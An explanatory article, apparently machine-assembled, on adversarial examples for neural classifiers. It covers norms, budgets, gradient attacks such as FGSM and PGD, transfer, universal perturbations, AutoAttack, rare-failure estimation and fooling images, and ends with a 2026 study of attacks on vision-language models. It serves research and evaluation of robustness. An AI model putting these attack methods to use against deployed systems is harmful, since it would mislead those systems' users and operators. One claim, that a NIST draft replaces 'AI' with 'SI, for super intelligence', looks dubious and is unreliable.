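# Adversarial examples and the unknown failure regions of neural networks

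## Classifiers, test sets and inputs nobody has checked

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the system gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, two photographs look identical to a person, but an image-recognition program labels one correctly and the other "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers have since produced them for speech recognition and text analysis too (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, *A decade of adversarial examples*, 2025).

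Adversarial examples matter to computer security because an attacker can use one to get past a face-recognition gate or a malware scanner. They also bear on a more general problem, which is that a neural network can score well on every test its builders run and still have large failure regions, meaning sets of inputs it gets wrong by the standard its builders intended it to meet. Adversarial examples are the clearest evidence that such regions exist and lie close to ordinary inputs.

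### A classifier divides up a space

A classifier is a function that assigns every possible input to one of a fixed set of classes. Research often uses colour images 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. This input space contains 256 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with 7,399 digits. Nearly all of them look like coloured static, but a classifier with ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", still gives each of them one of its ten labels.

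The function divides input space into ten regions, one for each class. The surface where two regions meet is called a decision boundary, and crossing it changes the label. A neural network computes the label in layers. Trusov and colleagues describe each layer as multiplying its input by a table of numbers called weights, adding further numbers called biases, and applying a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of training examples.

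Training might use 50,000 labelled images. For every other possible image, the label is whatever the trained weights produce. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough network can approximate practically any function, so limited expressive power does not explain the errors. Trusov and colleagues see the main difficulty as the fact that nobody can write down the correct function. Training can use only examples of it.

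An output can also only be an error if there is a right answer. The right answer for a photograph of a frog is the label people would give it, but static has no right answer among the ten classes unless the builders have said what they want. Theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming a "ground truth" function that gives each input exactly one correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) make that assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, and suggest that the label could, for example, come from a person's judgement of the image.

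### Two meanings of "black box"

People call neural networks black boxes for two reasons. One is that users may not have access to the weights, as when a customer sends an image to a company's server and receives a label. Security researchers normally use the term in this sense.

The other reason is that the computation is hard to interpret. A researcher who has every weight and can repeat every multiplication may still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why the result is "frog". Szegedy and colleagues meant this when they wrote that networks learn "uninterpretable solutions". Publishing the weights solves the access problem but not this one.

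A reader can work out which cases a short written rule, such as "reject applicants under 18", gets wrong just by reading it, but nobody can do that with a network's millions of weights. A researcher can, however, use the weights to compute how a small change to each of the 3,072 input numbers would move each score, which is enough to search for errors efficiently without understanding the network. Without such a search, researchers usually try inputs and count the mistakes.

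### What a test set establishes

Developers estimate how often a classifier errs by running it on a test set of labelled inputs kept out of training. If its true error rate is p and the n test inputs are independent random draws, the probability that it labels them all correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the classifier makes no errors on the test set, its true error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

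For n = 10,000 the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a million images a day could still make 300 errors daily. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require testing three billion images without a mistake. Few classifiers label even 10,000 test images without error. One that mislabels 500 of them has an estimated error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 5.4%.

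This is good evidence, and it requires no understanding of the network. But it holds only for inputs collected in the same way as the test images. If those were all daylight photographs, the bound does not cover photographs taken at night. Trusov and colleagues apply the same condition to training when they say that a well-trained network is accurate on new samples "that belong to the same distribution". The bound also does not hold if the builders tried many networks and kept the one with the best test score, because the test images then helped to choose the network.

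An attacker deliberately breaks the condition. If one in a billion ordinary photographs falls into a failure region, 10,000 random tests have about a one in 100,000 chance of hitting it, so the builders will almost certainly never learn of it. An attacker who finds the region another way can submit an image from it every time.

A region that is improbable in this sense can still lie very near to ordinary images. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a test photograph by at most 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255 is hard to see. Each number can take up to 17 values within that range, so the photograph has up to 17 to the power 3,072 close neighbours, a number with 3,780 digits. Testing a classifier on the photograph checks none of these neighbours. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image, although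 their directed search found one near every image they tried.

### Distance, budget and target

A precise definition of "slightly altered" needs a measure of distance. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ for the difference between them, with every number rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two measures, called norms, dominate the literature:

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each of the 3,072 numbers, add the squares and take the square root.
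- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number, however many others change too.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two alterations in opposite order. Moving all 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 RGB image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Moving a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both norms, so the single change is about thirty times larger by L∞ but smaller by L2. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its author states the norm. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change would be to a person.

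The perturbation budget, ε, is the farthest an attack may move the original image x, so the permitted images form a ball of radius ε around x. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds any image in the ball that the classifier labels wrongly. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. Targeted attacks need at least as large a change, because the nearest image labelled "truck" cannot be closer than the nearest image with any wrong label. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the extra distance was modest.

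Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem without a fixed budget. For a classifier f, an image x and a chosen label l, they sought the δ with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + δ) = l and every number in x + δ stays between 0 and 1, which keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is generally hard to compute, so they approximated it.

### Three definitions that can disagree

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature of what makes the label of x′ wrong. Each compares f(x′), the classifier's label for the altered image, with something different. Let c be the ground truth function, so that c(x) is the right label for the original image and c(x′) is the right label for the altered one.

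- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's label differs from the one it gave before.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The label is wrong for the altered image.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The label is wrong for the original image.

Suppose the original is a small, blurred photograph of a house number that people read as 3. Darkening a few pixels on the left closes both loops, so people read the altered image as 8. Three classifiers receive both images.

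| Classifier | Label for the original (right: 3) | Label for the altered image (right: 8) | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| B | 3 | 3 | no | yes | no |
| C | 8 | 8 | no | no | yes |

Classifier A labels both the original and the altered image correctly, yet the altered image counts as an adversarial example against it under two of the definitions. Classifier B misses a real change in the digit and mislabels the altered image, which counts as an adversarial example only under the error-region definition. Classifier C mislabels the original image and happens to label the altered one correctly.

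The disagreement disappears when the classifier labels the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, and the three conditions become one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that accurate classifiers and small changes bring most practical work close to this case. Besides limiting the attacker, the budget is therefore supposed to be small enough that people don't have to relabel each altered image. When the budget is too large for that, as with the blurred 3, some correct answers are counted as adversarial examples.

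Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input it is given. Under this definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, whereas under the other two it may have many. They also show how much the measures can differ, using random strings of bits as inputs. The true rule outputs "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1, and the learned rule has the same form but a different list. Suppose the true list has 3 bits and the learned list has those 3 and 27 more. A random string has about 15 zeros among the 30 learned bits, so an attacker must flip about 15 bits to change the learned rule's output. To cause an error, the attacker only needs to set the 3 true bits to 1, which takes 1.5 flips on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still outputs "no". The learned rule therefore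 appears ten times as robust as it is when robustness is measured by prediction change.

The practical objection to the error-region definition is that someone has to know the correct label, c(x′). Diochnos and colleagues reply that a definition is separate from the method of estimating it, and that the other two definitions can serve as approximations. Their definition also connects adversarial examples to ordinary testing. They define the risk at distance r as the probability that a randomly drawn input has some misclassified input within distance r of it. At r = 0 this is the plain error rate, which a test set estimates. At any larger r the test set gives only a lower limit on the risk, because nobody has checked the neighbouring inputs. An input counts towards the risk if a misclassified neighbour exists, even if that neighbour is too hard for anyone to find.

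### From spam filters to neural networks

Researchers studied this problem before it had its current name. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers then common in spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and an advertisement scores 5, a spammer can add five harmless words worth −0.5 each, which brings the total down to 2.5 and gets the advertisement through the filter.

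In 2013 Biggio and colleagues, and independently Szegedy and colleagues, showed that such tricks also work on non-linear classifiers, which many researchers had hoped would resist them. Both groups used the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each part of the input on the classifier's output. Biggio and colleagues studied classifiers that separate malicious inputs from benign ones, including small neural networks, and looked for the altered input that the classifier would pass as benign with the greatest confidence. Szegedy and colleagues studied deep networks for image recognition and looked for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify an image. Their result attracted far more attention, probably because the changes were so small. Anyone can see the extra words in a spam message, but the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.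 The networks that misclassified them were also among the best of their day.

### What an attacker knows and can do

A search produces an adversarial example, so the example's meaning depends on what the searcher had to work with. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a new draft of its taxonomy, Special Publication 2400-102 E2026, and invited comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks as well as give answers. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI".

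For classifiers, the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues lists six capabilities an attacker may have. The attacker may control part of the training data, the network's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code. Another capability is query access, which means sending inputs and receiving outputs. The sixth, "label limit", covers attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Adversarial examples exploit errors the network already has, and they require control of the input at the time of use, often together with query access. An attacker who controls the training data, the parameters or the code can plant new errors.

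Trusov and colleagues consider the word "attack" misleading. They argue that because the alteration doesn't affect people, there must be a function that gives the right answer on both the original and the altered image, and the network has not learned it. This is a persuasive account of where the fault lies, but the language of attack is still useful for recording how much information and effort it took to find the fault.

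Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume one who does to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's answers to queries. A gray-box attacker is in between and may know, for example, the architecture but not the weights. These labels describe only access, so a white-box attacker can know everything about a network whose computation nobody can interpret.

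How a black-box attacker proceeds depends on what the target network returns for each query. If it returns the score for every class, the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the weights, by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker can start from an image that the network assigns to a different class from the original, then move along the decision boundary towards the original. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute network and then send it to the target, because many adversarial examples transfer from one network to another.

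## Searching for the nearest error

Most searches for adversarial examples follow the gradient, which an attacker can compute from the network's weights. They differ in how many steps they take and in how close they come to the nearest error.

### The 2013 search

Szegedy and colleagues replaced their targeted problem with an approximation that standard software can handle. For an image x and a target label l, they minimised

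c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

over all changes r that keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term grows with the size of the change. The second is the training loss computed as if l were the correct label, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in l. The constant c sets the price of distance. If c is too large, the cheapest solution leaves the image almost as it was, and if c is too small, the image moves further than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched over values of c, using a general-purpose minimisation method called L-BFGS for each one. A network's loss can have many local minima, so a closer error than the one they found may exist.

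They attacked small classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits. They also attacked AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, and QuocNet, which has about a billion parameters and learned from some 10 million YouTube images. They measured each change by its root-mean-square size per pixel. The average for AlexNet over 64 images was 0.0065, or 1.7 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The MNIST networks with two hidden layers needed changes of about 0.06, or 15 steps. A classifier labelled none of the adversarial digits correctly, but it still labelled 51% of digits correctly after random noise about 16 times as large had made them hardly readable.

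To test whether the errors were accidents of a single training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half. They then altered test images just enough to fool one network and gave the altered images to the others.

| Images given to the second network | Error, both networks trained on the same half | Error, networks trained on different halves |
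|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network (about 0.06) | 6% and 26% | 5% to 8% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 96% and 98% | 22% to 50% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | about 3% | about 3% |

A change that barely fools one network usually fails on a network trained on other data. A somewhat larger change in the same direction often fools the second network, while noise of the same size has almost no effect. Researchers found this pattern in small networks and have since found it in much larger ones.

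### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be improbable individually but close to every point in input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a simpler explanation that applies even to a classifier with no hidden layers.

Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding the results. An attacker may change each number by at most ε. A change of δᵢ in xᵢ moves the score by wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each input number then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

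ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. If the average absolute weight is m, the total equals ε·m·n. It grows with the number of inputs n, although no single input has changed by more than ε.

For a 32×32 colour image, n is 3,072. Suppose ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by ε moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them by ε in the right directions moves it by 0.031 × 30.72, or about 0.96. If the attacker chooses each direction at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The directed change moves the score about 55 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of n. If the label changes once the score has moved by 0.5, the directed attack needs changes only slightly larger than half of ε, while random changes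 of size ε would have to move the score by 29 standard deviations.

A neural network isn't linear, but near any given input its loss is approximately linear, with the gradient in the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1. The attack needs only one gradient computation, whereas the 2013 search needed a series of minimisations. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network, of a type called maxout, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

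Such a crude attack probably wouldn't work so well if networks were highly non-linear around their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction and recorded the ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. This is evidence against the idea that errors are scattered like the rational numbers, since such errors would appear and disappear along the line.

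Linearity could also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that causes an error in one should cause the same error in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for the maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a network built from units that respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't account for all of it. Superposition, in which features overlap inside the network, is another proposed cause.

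However, high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile, because it lets real differences between classes add up just as small changes do. If frogs and trucks differed by 0.2 in every input number, in the direction of the weights above, their scores would be about 6 apart, and an attack that shifts the score by 0.96 would rarely change the predicted class. For the classifier to be fragile, its weights must also depend on differences that are small in each pixel, and the linear argument does not explain why training produces such weights.

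### Many small steps

A single large step can miss an error if the gradient changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a method called projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient after each small step. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
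2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, and if the network still answers correctly, try again from another random start.

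In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the next two steps take it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

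The extra steps find more errors. One of their networks, trained on adversarial examples, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network was the same in every test, so the drop of about 10 percentage points between the first attack and the last came from errors that the one-step search had missed.

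Mądry and colleagues also tried to find out how much PGD misses. For several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse errors, but accepted that isolated ones might exist where such attacks rarely search.

### Why random testing misses nearby errors

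Testers often add random noise to an image to see whether its label changes. Suppose the decision boundary near the image is a flat surface at distance d, measured by the L2 norm. A search that follows the gradient moves straight toward the boundary and reaches it after a distance d. Random noise of length 10d crosses the boundary only if its component in that direction is greater than d, a tenth of its total length.

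If the nearest error lies at distance d from an image, across a flat boundary, a random step of length 10d reaches it when at least a tenth of the step's length points straight toward the boundary. In three dimensions this happens 45% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given line. The share of its length along the line has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or 0.018, so a tenth is more than 5.5 standard deviations. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 10d crosses the boundary about once in 67 million draws. A tester who tries 10,000 noisy copies of the image has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of seeing an error, although one lies ten times closer than the copies.

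*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a point is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability that it falls across a flat boundary at distance d is at most ½(1 − d²/δ²)^(n/2), which shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows. With δ = 10d and n = 3,072, the bound is about 1 in 10 million.

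They then tested real networks, most of them trained to tell two classes apart. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images for the typical pair of classes. They tried 2,000 random changes to each of those images, limiting the size of the changes to a multiple of the successful attack's size. When the limit was twice the attack's size, at least one change caused an error on 0.17% of the images. The figure rose to 2.57% at five times the size and 40.57% at ten times. For ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94.2% of images, but random changes up to ten times as large caused errors on only 2.5% of those.

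The results fit the theory at small noise levels but not at large ones. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws at ten times the distance should produce an error for fewer than one image in 30,000, far below 40%. Either the boundary bends towards the image in other directions, or the attack missed the nearest error and the true distance was smaller.

Larger noise can still reveal something about nearby errors. For a flat boundary, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave the exact relation

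d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input number, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If a classifier errs on 1% of copies with σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies themselves typically lie 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far.

Ford and colleagues checked this on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary would predict. This suggests that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from the networks' ordinary mistakes in heavy noise, and that we don't need to assume a strangely shaped boundary to explain them.

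A tester could therefore raise the noise until errors appear and use the error rate to estimate the distance to the nearest one, but the estimate can be far off. Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur.

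### Directions that fool many images and many networks

The searches described so far start afresh for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change that would fool a network on most images. They began with a change v of zero and went through a set of images one by one. Whenever adding v to an image didn't change the network's label, they computed the smallest further change that would push the image across the boundary, added it to v, and shrank the result to fit the budget. They kept going through the set until v fooled the network on a large enough share of the images.

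They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 others. With a budget of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, v changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the test images, depending on the network. They counted every change of label, including changes on images the network had already got wrong. A v computed for one network also changed between 39% and 74% of the labels given by another.

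For this to happen, the decision boundaries around different images must face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this idea on a network called CaffeNet. They computed the shortest route to the boundary from each of many images, then found the 100 directions that best summarised those routes. They then compared three changes of the same L2 size. A random change drawn from the whole input space, which has more than 100,000 dimensions, altered 10% of labels. A random mixture of only the 100 directions altered nearly 38%, and the universal change altered 85%.

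In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a network on a single image. When the loss is roughly linear, a change of fixed length fools the network if the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient is at least some threshold α. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can meet this threshold, so α = 0.15 allows up to 44.

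For one pair of small MNIST networks, they found an average of 44 such directions on the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. So the failure region near a digit is broad, and the two networks share much of it. The often-quoted figure of 25 applies only to this pair. For two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the averages were 15 and 2. The changes to the images were also large, with an L2 norm of up to 5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is 0.18 per pixel, about three times what Szegedy and colleagues needed.

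Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two networks' boundaries are. When they moved MNIST digits in the direction of an attack, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was typically only 0.32 from the first, so a change about a fifth larger than needed to reach the first boundary will often cross both. This fits the 2013 result that slightly enlarged changes transferred much better than minimal ones.

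Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models, though. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which linear and quadratic classifiers were both accurate and vulnerable, but adversarial examples made for one did not work on the other. Whether two models share errors depends on the data and the kinds of model, as well as on how fragile each model is.

### Vision-language models in 2026

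Most of these experiments used classifiers that are now obsolete. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, have the same weakness. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which all have openly available weights. They asked each model "What is shown in the image?" about 100 ImageNet photographs at each perturbation budget. The largest budget, measured by the L∞ norm, let each pixel value change by at most 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the 255 steps between pixel values.

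A vision-language model produces text instead of a short list of class scores, so an attack has no class boundary to push the scores across. The attack instead alters the photograph to make the model's internal activations as different as possible from those for the original. It also steers the activations into directions that the next layer almost erases, so less information about the image gets through. After 1,000 gradient steps, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared the model's new description with its original one, using automatic measures of similarity in meaning and wording.

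Descriptions from all three models became less similar to the originals as the budget grew. Qwen2.5-VL's changed most and Gemma-3's least. The new attack also did more damage than six earlier methods with the same budget, although on Gemma-3 the extra damage to meaning was below 1%. At 4 to 7 billion parameters, the models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the attacker had full access to their weights. The experiment shows that models of this kind remain vulnerable to tiny changes, but it doesn't show how easily someone could attack a larger model through a company's server. The similarity measures compare the new description with the old one, so they don't directly show that the new one is wrong.

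### When a search finds nothing

A successful search proves that the budget contains an error, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the budget contains no error, because the search may have missed one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons why PGD fails. One is its fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a poor solution. The other is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is almost completely confident in the right label, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. They demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were almost all zero. Dividing every class score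 by the same constant restored the gradients without changing any predicted label, and PGD then found many errors it had missed.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same method with a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which doesn't change when someone rescales the scores. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
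- FAB, which also aims at nine wrong labels and looks for the smallest change that reaches each one.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. In all but two cases, it found more errors than the original papers had reported. For 13 networks, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported, and several defences failed outright. The original evaluations had mostly used PGD or a weaker attack, so the networks seemed robust partly because the search had missed errors.

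AutoAttack has the same limitation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, its best known accuracy. The second figure allows for other attacks that find errors AutoAttack misses. Any robust accuracy obtained by search is therefore an upper bound, which a better search can lower. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof covering every input in the ball, can rule out further errors.

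### Failure probabilities too small to sample

Finding one error near an image also doesn't show how common such errors are. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argued that manufacturers often need to know this. A network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly make some errors, so its manufacturer needs to know whether their probability is acceptably low. Estimating that probability by direct sampling is impractical when errors are very rare. For the flat boundary above, a tester would need 6.7 billion noisy copies of the image to see about 100 errors.

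They adapted a method from statistics called adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a probability distribution over inputs, such as all points within the budget being equally likely, and a measure of how close each input is to causing an error. For a classifier, the measure can be the highest wrong score minus the right score, which reaches zero at the decision boundary. The method then proceeds as follows:

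1. Draw a large number of inputs at random and compute the measure for each.
2. Keep the best fraction, say the 10% closest to an error, and record the value that separates them from the rest as the first level.
3. Copy the survivors until the sample is back to its original size, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat with the new sample, so that each round sets a level closer to zero.
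5. When the level reaches zero, multiply together the fractions kept in each round. The product estimates the probability of an error.

For the flat boundary, seven rounds at 10% and a last one at about 15% give 0.1⁷ × 0.15, or about 1 in 67 million. With 10,000 inputs per round, the eight rounds use 80,000 inputs plus the random moves.

If no error exists, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, which is a statistical conclusion and not a proof. The method also relies on the measure rising as inputs approach an error. If a failure region is small and isolated, and the measure rises only very close to it, the sample may move towards higher values elsewhere and never enter the region.

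Language models raise a further difficulty because text is made of discrete units, so a tester can't change a sentence by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each result to correct for the changed distribution. The other approach fits a simple statistical model to the network's internal activations and uses it to calculate the probability. In tests on small models with eight kinds of input, both importance-sampling methods had a lower average error than the best activation-based estimate. Webb and colleagues had rejected importance sampling for images because it works poorly in many dimensions, so this result is better than their view would suggest.

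*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies multi-level splitting to trained language models by moving the samples through activation space, where small steps are possible. The method estimates the probability of the rare event but does not defend against it. Like a test-set error rate, the estimate holds only for the input distribution that the tester assumes.

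## What networks recognise that people do not

Most of the searches described so far start from an ordinary image and look for an error close by. A search can also start from static or a blank image and look for any image that a network labels with high confidence. People usually cannot recognise anything in the images it finds, so these images give evidence about failure regions far from any photograph.

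### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called these inputs "fooling images". They made them for AlexNet and for LeNet, a small network trained on the MNIST digits. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Keep an archive with one image per class, the one with the highest confidence for that class so far.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and make a random change to it.
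3. Run the network on the changed image. If its confidence in any class beats that of the archived image, put the new image in the archive instead.
4. Repeat from step 2 for thousands of generations.

One version of the search changed each pixel independently, which produces static. Another evolved a formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a public website had already bred recognisable pictures from such formulas, so the search could have produced them too, but it rarely did.

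In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced patches of static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, with its 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to the network's confidence on real photographs. Following the gradient from the average ImageNet image also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

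Many of the patterns contain fragments of the object named in the label. The "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The algorithm favours any features that separate one class from the other 999, and a few colours and textures can be enough. Some of the patterns also fool networks with a different design. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing.

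Nguyen and colleagues attributed the result to classifiers learning only to separate the classes. The region for "starfish" can therefore extend far beyond anything that looks like a starfish, and an image deep inside it can get a very high score. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could discount such scores, but in 2014 no such model worked well on images as large as ImageNet's.

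Adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own didn't help on MNIST. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network had partly learned to detect the pattern-making formula. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the public website into the "fooling" class.

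Static has no correct label, but a network's confidence in its answer can still be wrong. For some patches of static, AlexNet gave one class a probability of more than 99%, when it could have given each of its 1,000 classes about 0.1%.

### Measuring the set of confident answers

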